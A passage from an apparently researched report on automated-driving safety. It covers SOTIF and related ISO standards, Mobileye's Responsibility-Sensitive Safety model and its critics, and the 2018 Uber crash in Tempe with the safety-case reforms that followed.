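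The search for unknown scenarios is more open-ended. Engineers can vary conditions at random in simulation, send cars down unfamiliar streets, and run long fleet tests. They might discover that the car still fails to detect the woman when large shopping bags hide the wheels of her bicycle. That scenario moves into area 2, and they have to fix it too.

Finally, reviewers go through all the results and decide whether to recommend release. They need an argument that the remaining risk is low enough, so this step closely resembles reviewing a safety case.

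After release, the developer has to keep checking its estimate of the risk. Reichenbächer and colleagues list events a car could record for this purpose, including emergency reactions and unexpected takeovers by a driver. The estimate can also become outdated even if the car doesn't change. For example, if a city stopped fining people for jaywalking, the robotaxi might encounter jaywalkers more often.

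### How much of the unknown remains

Developers can't count the hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criterion "with sufficient confidence", but it doesn't limit how many may remain or how likely they may be. Instead, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk.

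This is reasonable because safety depends on how often cars meet dangerous surprises and how bad these are. Suppose test cars come across 20 new hazardous scenarios in their first million kilometres and five in their second. The developer still doesn't know how many are left, but it can estimate that the cars now meet a new one roughly every 200,000 km. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) cites a framework by Edward Schwalb that takes a similar approach, bounding the remaining risk step by step.

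But such estimates are precise only for fairly common surprises. Under the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that the robotaxi hits people in the dark no more than once in 50 million km requires 150 million km of night driving without such a collision. A hundred cars driving 300 km a night would need almost 14 years. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the published ways of reducing this kind of test driving and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace it. The car parts supplier Continental funded their work and would presumably have welcomed a cheaper method, which makes the negative result more credible.

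Koopman and Widen make the more basic criticism that concepts of safety based on identified hazards may not be adequate for an open world. The standard recognises that developers will discover hazards by experiment, but presumes they can make the specification complete enough before deployment. Koopman and Widen also object that the standards focus on crashes. A robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash and blocks a fire engine may hurt nobody directly, but can still lead to a death elsewhere.

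The 2022 standard added monitoring because some hazards will only appear once vehicles are in service. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, want to go further and use customers' cars to learn how often each kind of scenario occurs. This data could replace much of the guesswork about exposure, but the researchers had not yet settled on a method for representing how the many variables depend on one another.

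However, monitoring can miss hazards that the car fails to detect. A car that never recognised the woman would not brake for her, and if she jumped out of the way, there would be no emergency reaction to record, nor any takeover if the car had no driver. Developers could find some of these cases by reanalysing stored sensor data with better software, but only events the car detects trigger a recording. People would also be exposed to the hazard while the developer was learning about it.

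A car might instead detect when it meets something unfamiliar. Henriksson and colleagues argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a requirement for a "supervisor", a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. They tested three supervisors on four neural networks trained to sort small pictures into ten categories. The supervisors had to reject between 46% and 72% of ordinary photographs to catch 95% of those from a different collection. With one of the networks, they had to reject nearly all ordinary pictures to catch 95% of images made of random noise. These were small research networks, not a car's perception system, and newer methods may do better. But supervisors of this quality could not solve the problem, because a car that treated half of its ordinary journeys as unfamiliar would be useless.

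Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term. Defining the term by its causes or consequences would make the definitions circular. They conclude that SOTIF itself is not clearly defined and suggest starting from harm and building the other definitions on it.

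The wording affects the reported rates. If one team counted every time the robotaxi was slow to brake for a pedestrian, and another counted only the times it would have hit her, they would report very different rates for the same car. The wording also matters in law. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors of such systems to be competent in ISO 21448, and Germany accepts compliance with the standard as evidence of a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

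### ISO/PAS 8800: data and learned components

ISO 21448 applies to machine learning but gives developers limited help with it. Mohseni and colleagues observed that the 2019 version treated a learned model as a black box and recommended improving its performance and robustness, which is very hard. In 2024 ISO published a further specification, ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

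It sets out a development cycle based on the V model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers begin with a safety argument and requirements for the AI system, then manage the data and build the model. The requirements are based partly on a definition of the inputs the model should expect and on weaknesses found in service. For the robotaxi, a developer might require that the training data contain enough examples of people with bicycles at night, at every relevant distance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the change as a shift of attention from the implementation to the data and tools.

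The three documents can apply in different combinations. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) studied software that estimates how much charge a battery has left. The paper applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because the system had no complex sensors.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for the learned component, such as an error rate, but nobody has done this for level 3 systems. The robotaxi shows why setting these targets is difficult. Suppose its network misses a person in 10% of images, and 40 successive images show the woman. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing her in all 40 would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. But every image has the same bicycle and darkness, so a network that misses her once may well miss her every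 time. The error rate per image is therefore a poor guide to how often the car would hit someone.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers large language models in vehicles, where a slow response could delay steering. It finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models, and that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, roughly whether a model pursues what people want it to.

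### ISO/TS 5083: the whole automated driving system

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the automated driving system as a whole. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for levels 3 to 5, even though ISO 21448 formally covers those levels. ISO/TS 5083 adds principles for safe design, criteria for acceptable risk, and several layers of verification and validation. It also covers monitoring after deployment and cybersecurity, which ISO 21448 leaves out. Under ISO/TS 5083, the safety case is the proof that a particular driving feature is acceptably safe in a particular environment.

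SOTIF has not removed the difficulty with rare events. A draft quoted by Betschinske and colleagues suggested that a level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a current level 2 system. Developers could not feasibly drive the distance that the level 2 method would require for level 3. The draft's suggestion is practical, but it means that test driving can supply only part of the proof. Some companies had already proposed ways to supply the rest, including in the paper from which ISO/TS 5083 developed.

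## Safety models written by the companies: RSS and Safety First

In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel bought that year, proposed to prove mathematically that a self-driving car would never cause a crash through its own decisions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the company's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Two years later eleven companies, including Intel, published *Safety First*, a much broader guide to developing and testing automated cars. Employees of companies with products to sell wrote both documents, and both contributed to international standards.

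### Why Mobileye wanted a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock had already shown that demonstrating safety through mileage was impractical even for a much less demanding target.

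Mobileye's researchers did not trust simulation to fill the gap. Even if a simulator predicted one software version's crash rate almost perfectly, a new version might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses nearby drivers, and the simulation would not show the danger if nobody had modelled their reaction. Lists of test scenarios have a different weakness, because developers can tune a car to pass them.

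Their alternative starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. They wanted to turn this duty into rules precise enough to check, without making the car so timid that it blocks traffic. There are five rules:

- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way. A car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction, if it has room.
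- Take care where something blocks the view.
- Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

### The safe following distance

For the rule about the car in front, the researchers imagined that the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. The smallest safe gap between them is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, and b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

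Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The four terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres. Adding the first three and subtracting the fourth gives a safe gap of about 40 metres, which is the familiar two-second gap. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the safe gap to 22 metres.

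| Assumption changed from the first example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
| Response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 57 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |

A car that follows at 30 metres therefore breaks the rule under one set of assumptions and obeys it comfortably under another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that a high b_max makes the assumption more likely to hold but the driving more defensive, and that an infinite value would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. They wanted regulators to set the parameters, and expected the values to differ between robots and people and between dry, wet and icy roads.

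### What the proof covers

If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Mobileye calls this the proper response. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for a car that responds this way to stop in time. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting anything. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so it covers the whole journey.

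Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and concluded that no collisions can occur if every road user follows the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how computer scientists later checked the part about following distance with a theorem prover, a program that verifies the steps of a proof.

When other road users break the rules, Mobileye guarantees only that a car following its model won't be to blame for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the road users responsible for a crash as those who failed to make the proper response. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches at 50 km/h with a green light. The car may keep its normal speed because it may assume that she will stay on the pavement. It needs about 23 metres to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier for the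 monitor. If she steps out 15 metres ahead, the car has to brake and will probably still hit her, but it isn't responsible for the crash.

Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for a crash. In one of Mobileye's examples, a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, and the car behind has no room to swerve and hits it. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the car ahead had kept a safe distance. The car that swerved had not kept that distance, but it wasn't involved in the collision.

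The proof also assumes correct positions and speeds for everything nearby. If the perception network does not detect a woman pushing a bicycle, the car will not calculate a safe distance from her. Mobileye dealt with perception separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each subsystem made a dangerous mistake once in about 32,000 hours, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testers could check each subsystem with roughly 100,000 hours of recorded data, which is far more practical than driving 30 billion miles. But both subsystems could fail together in darkness or heavy rain, which would make the true rate of joint failure much higher.

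RSS can serve as the rule for the kind of monitor Koopman and Wagner recommended. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a version in which a simple controller brakes when the gap becomes unsafe, though it still depends on perception.

### The critique and Mobileye's answer

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when the braking limits are wrong or unknown. A car cannot determine how hard the one ahead can brake, because owners fit better brakes and tyres. Suppose the rear car in the example keeps its 22-metre gap, based on the front car braking at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car follows the rule exactly and still hits the front car at about 28 km/h.

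The car's estimate of its own braking is not much more reliable. Overheating, worn tyres or a splash of water can reduce braking, and cornering leaves the tyres less grip for stopping. Slopes also affect braking, especially on ice. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, no following distance is long enough on a 10% downhill slope, because gravity pulls the car forward as strongly as the tyres can hold it back, so it cannot slow down.

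Koopman and colleagues calculated that the safe gap between two cars at 90 km/h ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car could brake. A car with good grip needed about 40 metres behind another with good grip, but a car on ice needed about 695 metres behind the same vehicle. If a company always used the figure for ice, its car would be safe, but people would not want to ride in it or drive near it.

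Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, but the front one can brake only at 4 m/s² and the rear one at 8. The formula gives a minimum following distance of zero, so the cars could drive bumper to bumper. But the rear car would gain about 1.9 metres on the front one before its better brakes took effect, and hit it. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses a collision before then. Mobileye's proof had assumed that the front car brakes harder, so this case did not disprove the theorem, but an engineer who used only the formula might not notice the condition. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

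They proposed handling uncertainty about the road by dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own braking limits. One set might cover flat, dry motorway and another any road that could have ice. Engineers can prove the safe distance within each set, but they can't be certain that the car has chosen the right one. Near a bridge in almost freezing weather, the car should switch to the icy set before it detects any ice. Koopman and colleagues applied the same idea to streets with parked cars, where a car should slow right down if a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but if a car chooses the dry set just before an unseen patch of ice, the proof doesn't apply to the road ahead.

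This critique was also the closest thing to a reply from Mobileye. Intel paid for the research, and Jack Weast, one of its three authors, worked for Intel and was Mobileye's vice president for automated vehicle standards, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel and Auto Industry Leaders Publish New Automated Driving Safety Framework*. Mobileye had already suggested different parameters for wet and icy roads, and in *Vision Zero* (2019) it had extended the model to gentler patterns of braking. Neither change provides a way to determine how slippery the next 50 metres of road are. Intel had no reason to invent flaws in its own model, so the ones in the paper are probably real, but researchers with no ties to the company might have found others.

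The critics and Mobileye agreed that some assumptions are unavoidable. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that nobody can guarantee a car's future safety without assuming something about what other vehicles will do. The question of who should choose the assumptions remained open.

### From RSS to IEEE 2846

Intel took the model to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that a working group under Weast would start from RSS and aim to publish a mathematical model of safe decision-making within a year. The group took longer and produced something more modest. In 2020 it still planned to define one example model in the standard, and by then it had elected a vice chair from Waymo, a competitor (IEEE, 2020).

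IEEE (2022) published the standard, IEEE 2846, that April. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a developer's safety model must consider, but it doesn't require a particular formula. Weast told Fierce Electronics that about 30 members had adopted the standard, with one vote per organisation, and that RSS was one of several sources for it (*New safety standard governs self-driving cars*). He called the standard "a minimum bar and baseline" for governments to build on.

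By January 2023, Weast no longer chaired the group, and its three officers came from Uber, Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company (IEEE, 2023). The group later wrote separate guidance on how developers could find and check numerical values for the assumptions. That leaves developers much of the choice over these values, which changed the safe gap from 40 metres to 22, although Mobileye had wanted regulators to choose them. According to the scope statement on the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

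### Safety First for Automated Driving

RSS covers driving decisions, but a developer also has to deal with broken parts, weak sensors, hackers and inattentive drivers. Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) tried to cover all of these in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, for cars at automation levels 3 and 4. They worked for Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen, and Weast was again a co-author.

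Safety First begins with twelve principles, taken mostly from documents by public authorities and consumer associations. Four concern the person in the car. That person must know which tasks are still theirs, deliberately switch the system on or off, and get clear warning before having to take over. The car must also allow for automation's effects on the driver after a handover. Three principles require the car to cope with failures, stay within its operational design domain, and reduce the risk when it reaches its limits. The other five cover security, testing, data recording, protection of passengers in a crash, and behaviour in traffic.

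The overall goal is a "positive risk balance", meaning that the cars should be safer than the average human driver in the same conditions. How hard this is depends on the conditions. Wood and colleagues report one fatal crash per 228 million km in the United States but only one per 661 million km on German motorways. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers would take about 680 million km without a fatal crash in the United States and 2 billion km on German motorways. Wood and colleagues also accept that a car may be slightly worse than people in rare situations if it is better overall. Koopman and Widen later objected to this kind of trade-off.

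The guide's main contribution is combining three disciplines that had separate standards. Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h, the top speed of one of the guide's example systems, and its camera loses the lane markings.

| Why the camera loses the lane | Discipline | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun dazzles a camera that works properly | SOTIF | ISO/PAS 21448 |
| A cable to the camera breaks | Functional safety | ISO 26262 |
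| An attacker replaces the images | Cybersecurity | ISO/SAE 21434 |

In each case the car has to notice the problem and then slow down, hand over to the driver or stop safely. Engineers who analysed the causes separately might design three reactions that interfered with one another. Wood and colleagues instead derived a single list of 13 capabilities. Seven concern driving, from determining the car's location to noticing when it is performing below its specification, and six concern handovers and driving with reduced performance. They then matched the capabilities to sensors, software and other parts, and arranged these parts in a general architecture. Each discipline still needs its own methods, since an attacker may supply false images that look normal.

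Safety First was less useful on learned software. It had to extend the 2019 SOTIF document to levels 3 and 4, and it said that no existing standard solved the problem of assuring the safety of artificial intelligence. Its appendix on neural networks did not claim to solve the problem either.

### ISO/TR 4804 and ISO/TS 5083

ITS International reported that the companies behind Safety First meant to propose the guide's next version for international standardisation. In December 2020, about 17 months after the guide came out, ISO published the technical report ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles*. It opens with the same sentence as the guide, follows nearly the same chapters and keeps the appendix on neural networks. One change is that it pairs the positive risk balance with the avoidance of unreasonable risk, so being safer than the average driver is no longer the only stated aim.

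In April 2025 ISO replaced the report, ISO/TR 4804, with ISO/TS 5083, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) was already due for revision by that December. Neither the guide nor the report has a chapter on safety cases, whereas ISO/TS 5083 relies on them. The companies first described how to build and test a safe car, and the requirement to argue that a particular car was safe became central later.

### What the authors gained and what they knew

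Mobileye published RSS and its own system design in the same paper, where it claimed that the design satisfies RSS. RSS does not count test miles as evidence of safety, so it suits a company with a small fleet. If judges accepted the model, a manufacturer could also use its car's recorded data to show in court that someone else had failed to make the proper response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* lists attributing liability among the uses of RSS.

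Mobileye's commercial interest doesn't make the mathematics wrong, and RAND, which had no product to sell, had already rejected mileage on similar grounds. That interest is more relevant to the limits of the guarantee. The proof covers the car's decisions but not its perception, and it concerns who is to blame for a crash, which matters more to a manufacturer than to an injured pedestrian.

The eleven companies that wrote *Safety First* gained mainly in reputation and influence. HERE's *How the automotive industry is putting safety first for automated driving* explains that people need to know automated vehicles are safe, and that the companies wanted a definition of safety that the whole industry would recognise. But each company reserved the right to choose its own standards, and Intel's *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving*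 called the framework "non-binding". The guide set no test that a car could fail, and a company could take credit for writing it without promising to follow it.

Still, probably no one else could have written these documents at the time. The eleven companies made cars, chips, maps and sensors, and their engineers knew how these parts fail together. When NHTSA asked comma.ai in 2016 where its device worked, the agency depended on the company for the answer. Regulators could have hired such engineers, though probably not quickly enough to produce a comparable guide by 2019. Independent authors have interests too. Koopman, for example, worked for a safety company when he criticised RSS.

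RSS also made explicit something every automated car relies on when it follows another, an assumption about braking, whether or not its developers have written it down. With a formula, an outsider can ask a company for its value of b_min, test the brakes on a wet road, and check from recorded data whether the car kept its distance. The twelve principles are much harder to check. For example, one requires a car to "take into account situations that can typically be expected", and a company can always say that its car did.

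Company engineers are therefore well placed to write the method, but there is less reason to let them set the pass mark. Giving each organisation one vote, as IEEE did, makes it harder for a single company to write its product into a standard, but it does little to counter interests that most developers share, such as having a pass mark they can all meet. Mobileye originally suggested that regulators set the parameters. That would have given the decision to people who don't sell cars, although they would have needed the companies' data to make it well.

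## The Uber crash in Tempe and the safety case that followed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported 20 months after the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and traces most of what went wrong to decisions Uber had made months earlier.

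### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit, and the car was doing 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
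| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A few successive positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted her path partly from where such objects usually go, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane is along the lane. Uber had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the usual paths for pedestrians, so the software could predict such a crossing only from her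 movements, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so this was the kind of hazard that SOTIF covers.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the car waited one second before braking, because Uber expected false alarms and wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to them. During that second the software could recheck the hazard and the safety driver could take over, but the car did not alert her. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could still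 prevent the crash. It could not, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, planned a gentle slowdown, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the braking force had to build up so gradually. If it could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The more serious failure was in the four seconds before the delay, when the car had room to stop.

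The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off in automated mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

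### The safety driver

Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

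The driver knew that Uber banned phones, and her conduct is hard to defend. But people are consistently poor at watching for rare failures, and she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber relied on the driver's attention as the main protection in an emergency, even though it had good reason to expect that attention to lapse.

### Uber's organisation and Robbie Miller's warning

The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also acted as safety manager, though he had no experience in safety management.

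Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, helped by a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, usually after a report of a possible violation, they found some drivers breaking the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

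Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, had warned about much of this in an email on 13 March, five days before Herzberg's death, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*. Gizmodo Australia reports that the email went to the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, and to other executives and lawyers. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that the fleet "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". Smart Cities Dive adds that safety drivers were taking over every one to three miles, and that Miller complained of slow investigations, including one into a car that had driven along a pavement. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he wanted a second person back in every car. He left Uber in March.

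Miller's figures look much worse than the company's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over the 18 months before Tempe. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit Uber's. The two counts probably cover different events, because Miller blamed the drivers as well as the technology and may have included damage during manual driving. His proposed remedy didn't depend on the exact rate, and the NTSB later agreed that removing the second person had increased the risk.

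### What more test miles would not have shown

Uber's fleet had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Human drivers would average about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so completing it without a death was almost no evidence of safety. A reviewer could have learned a good deal about the fleet's safety from the design documents and staff records.

| Finding | Where Uber could have found it |
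|---|---|
| The software discarded an object's history when its label changed | Design of the tracking software |
| It did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Design of the prediction software |
| It would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Braking specification |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | List of changes to the car |
| Supervisors rarely checked the drivers | Records of camera reviews |
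| Nobody had safety as their only job | Organisation chart |

Test miles can even hide such problems. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, but if an alert driver braked early, nobody saw what the software would have done. The miles driven with two people aboard are also weak evidence of how safe testing was with only one.

Mileage statistics were still useful. Uber had a collision every 15,000 miles and a takeover every few miles, and it should have recognized from those rates that its software needed strong protection, though the rates could not show which protections were missing.

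### Changes before the return to the road

Uber stopped automated testing the next day and resumed on 20 December 2018, after internal and outside reviews. This time it left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had previously switched the braking off because it was incompatible with Uber's own system. Uber solved this in about nine months by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system had priority.

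The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when a crash was unavoidable. Uber replayed the crash in simulation and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This result is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other situations, because Uber had changed it after studying this crash.

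Two people again rode in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development teams, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

The department began building a safety management system, which is the set of roles, processes and audits an organisation uses to control risk. The NTSB describes four parts, each of which would have addressed something in Tempe. Safety policy assigns responsibilities, and nobody had done this properly. Risk management would have included examining the effects of switching off Volvo's braking. Safety assurance involves checking whether protections work, for example by reviewing the driver recordings. Safety promotion covers training and communication. In May 2019 Uber expected full implementation to take four to five years.

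### Uber's safety case framework

In July 2019 Uber published a framework for its safety case, which used a graphical notation to set out the claims it would have to support. In the best-known notation of this kind, Goal Structuring Notation, boxes contain claims, called goals, and arrows lead down to narrower goals and finally to evidence. Other symbols show the context in which a claim applies and the strategy by which the lower goals support the higher one.

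Uber divided its safety argument into several levels of numbered goals. Hunter (2019) quotes goal G4.3, that "potential harm from cyber intrusion is appropriately mitigated", in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Two levels below it, goal G4.3.4.2 was to use over-the-air updates to minimize how long security weaknesses last. Hunter pointed out that an update can threaten safety as much as an intrusion.

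He welcomed the publication but noted that it left out the strategy and context. Thomas (2019) was harsher in the same discussion, objecting that Uber had published goals without saying how safe was safe enough or what evidence would prove it. He asked why Uber had not started from the processes used by Airbus or Boeing. Another contributor thought the framework meant little unless it stated explicitly what environment the car was designed for.

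These criticisms are fair, because a framework without evidence cannot show that a car is safe, but it can still expose missing evidence. Suppose Uber had written down before the crash that "the safety driver will brake in time whenever the software cannot". To support this claim, Uber would have had to measure drivers' reaction times and look at the recordings, and would soon have found drivers on their phones. It would also have had to explain why the car gave no alert when its one-second delay began. The exercise works only if somebody has the authority to keep the cars off the road until the evidence exists.

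### Aurora's framework

By June 2021, Uber's self-driving unit belonged to Aurora, Chris Urmson's company, which published its own safety case framework that year. Nat Beuse, who had spoken for Uber about its safety report in 2020, now explained Aurora's framework. Five broad claims support the framework's top-level claim, "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads".

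The table lists the five claims with topics from Aurora's 2025 safety report, and matches them to what went wrong in Tempe.

| Claim | Topics in Aurora's report | Related failure in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | Operating conditions, testing, release decisions | Software that did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks |
| Fail-safe | Fault detection, redundancy | None, since the system reported no fault |
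| Continuously improving | Safety performance indicators, control of releases | Incidents that, according to Miller, Uber was slow to investigate |
| Resilient | Cybersecurity, incident response, foreseeable misuse | A driver watching television |
| Trustworthy | Safety management system, advisory board, vehicle operators | No safety division, and cameras that supervisors rarely checked |

Aurora adapts the framework to each use, such as driving with or without a person aboard. It has published the top four levels. One published claim, G3.1, is that the company measures safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. When it announced the framework, Aurora was still developing the supporting evidence internally, so outsiders could see what it intended to prove but not whether it had.

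### Reform or a condition for returning

Uber returned to the road seven months before it published its safety case framework, so the dates don't support the cynical view that it produced a safety case because it needed permission to drive again. Martin (2019), another engineer in the mailing-list discussion, observed that Uber had acted "belatedly - but without a regulator making them".

A cynical reading is more plausible for the safety self-assessment that Uber sent to NHTSA in November 2018, seven weeks before it resumed testing. Under Pennsylvania's new permit process, developers were asked to submit either such a report or a risk mitigation plan. The permit was legally voluntary, but every developer testing in the state had one, and Uber would have had difficulty returning without it. Uber also needed to regain public trust while the NTSB was still investigating and the company was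 preparing to sell shares.

The best evidence that Uber reformed comes from the changes that slowed it down. In November 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car, although Pennsylvania did not require a second person at that speed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in an interview with Aurora (2021) that the Board had classed Uber's response as exceeding what it recommended, a rating it had given for only five other highway safety recommendations since 2010. Aurora was the unit's new owner and had an interest in publicising the rating, but the Board had made that assessment itself.

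Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted in Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, called Uber's 2020 update a "so-called report" and said that a consumer-focused agency would have made such disclosures mandatory long ago. His complaint is mainly about the regulator, and Uber could have reformed even if he is right.

On balance, Uber's reform seems real, though it came only after a death, and Miller's warning had not been enough. Putting a second person in the car is stronger evidence of reform than publishing the framework, because publishing goals takes little effort. But the framework's approach outlasted Uber's immediate need to restore its reputation, since Aurora still organised its 2025 safety report around the same kind of structure.

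### The Board's recommendations

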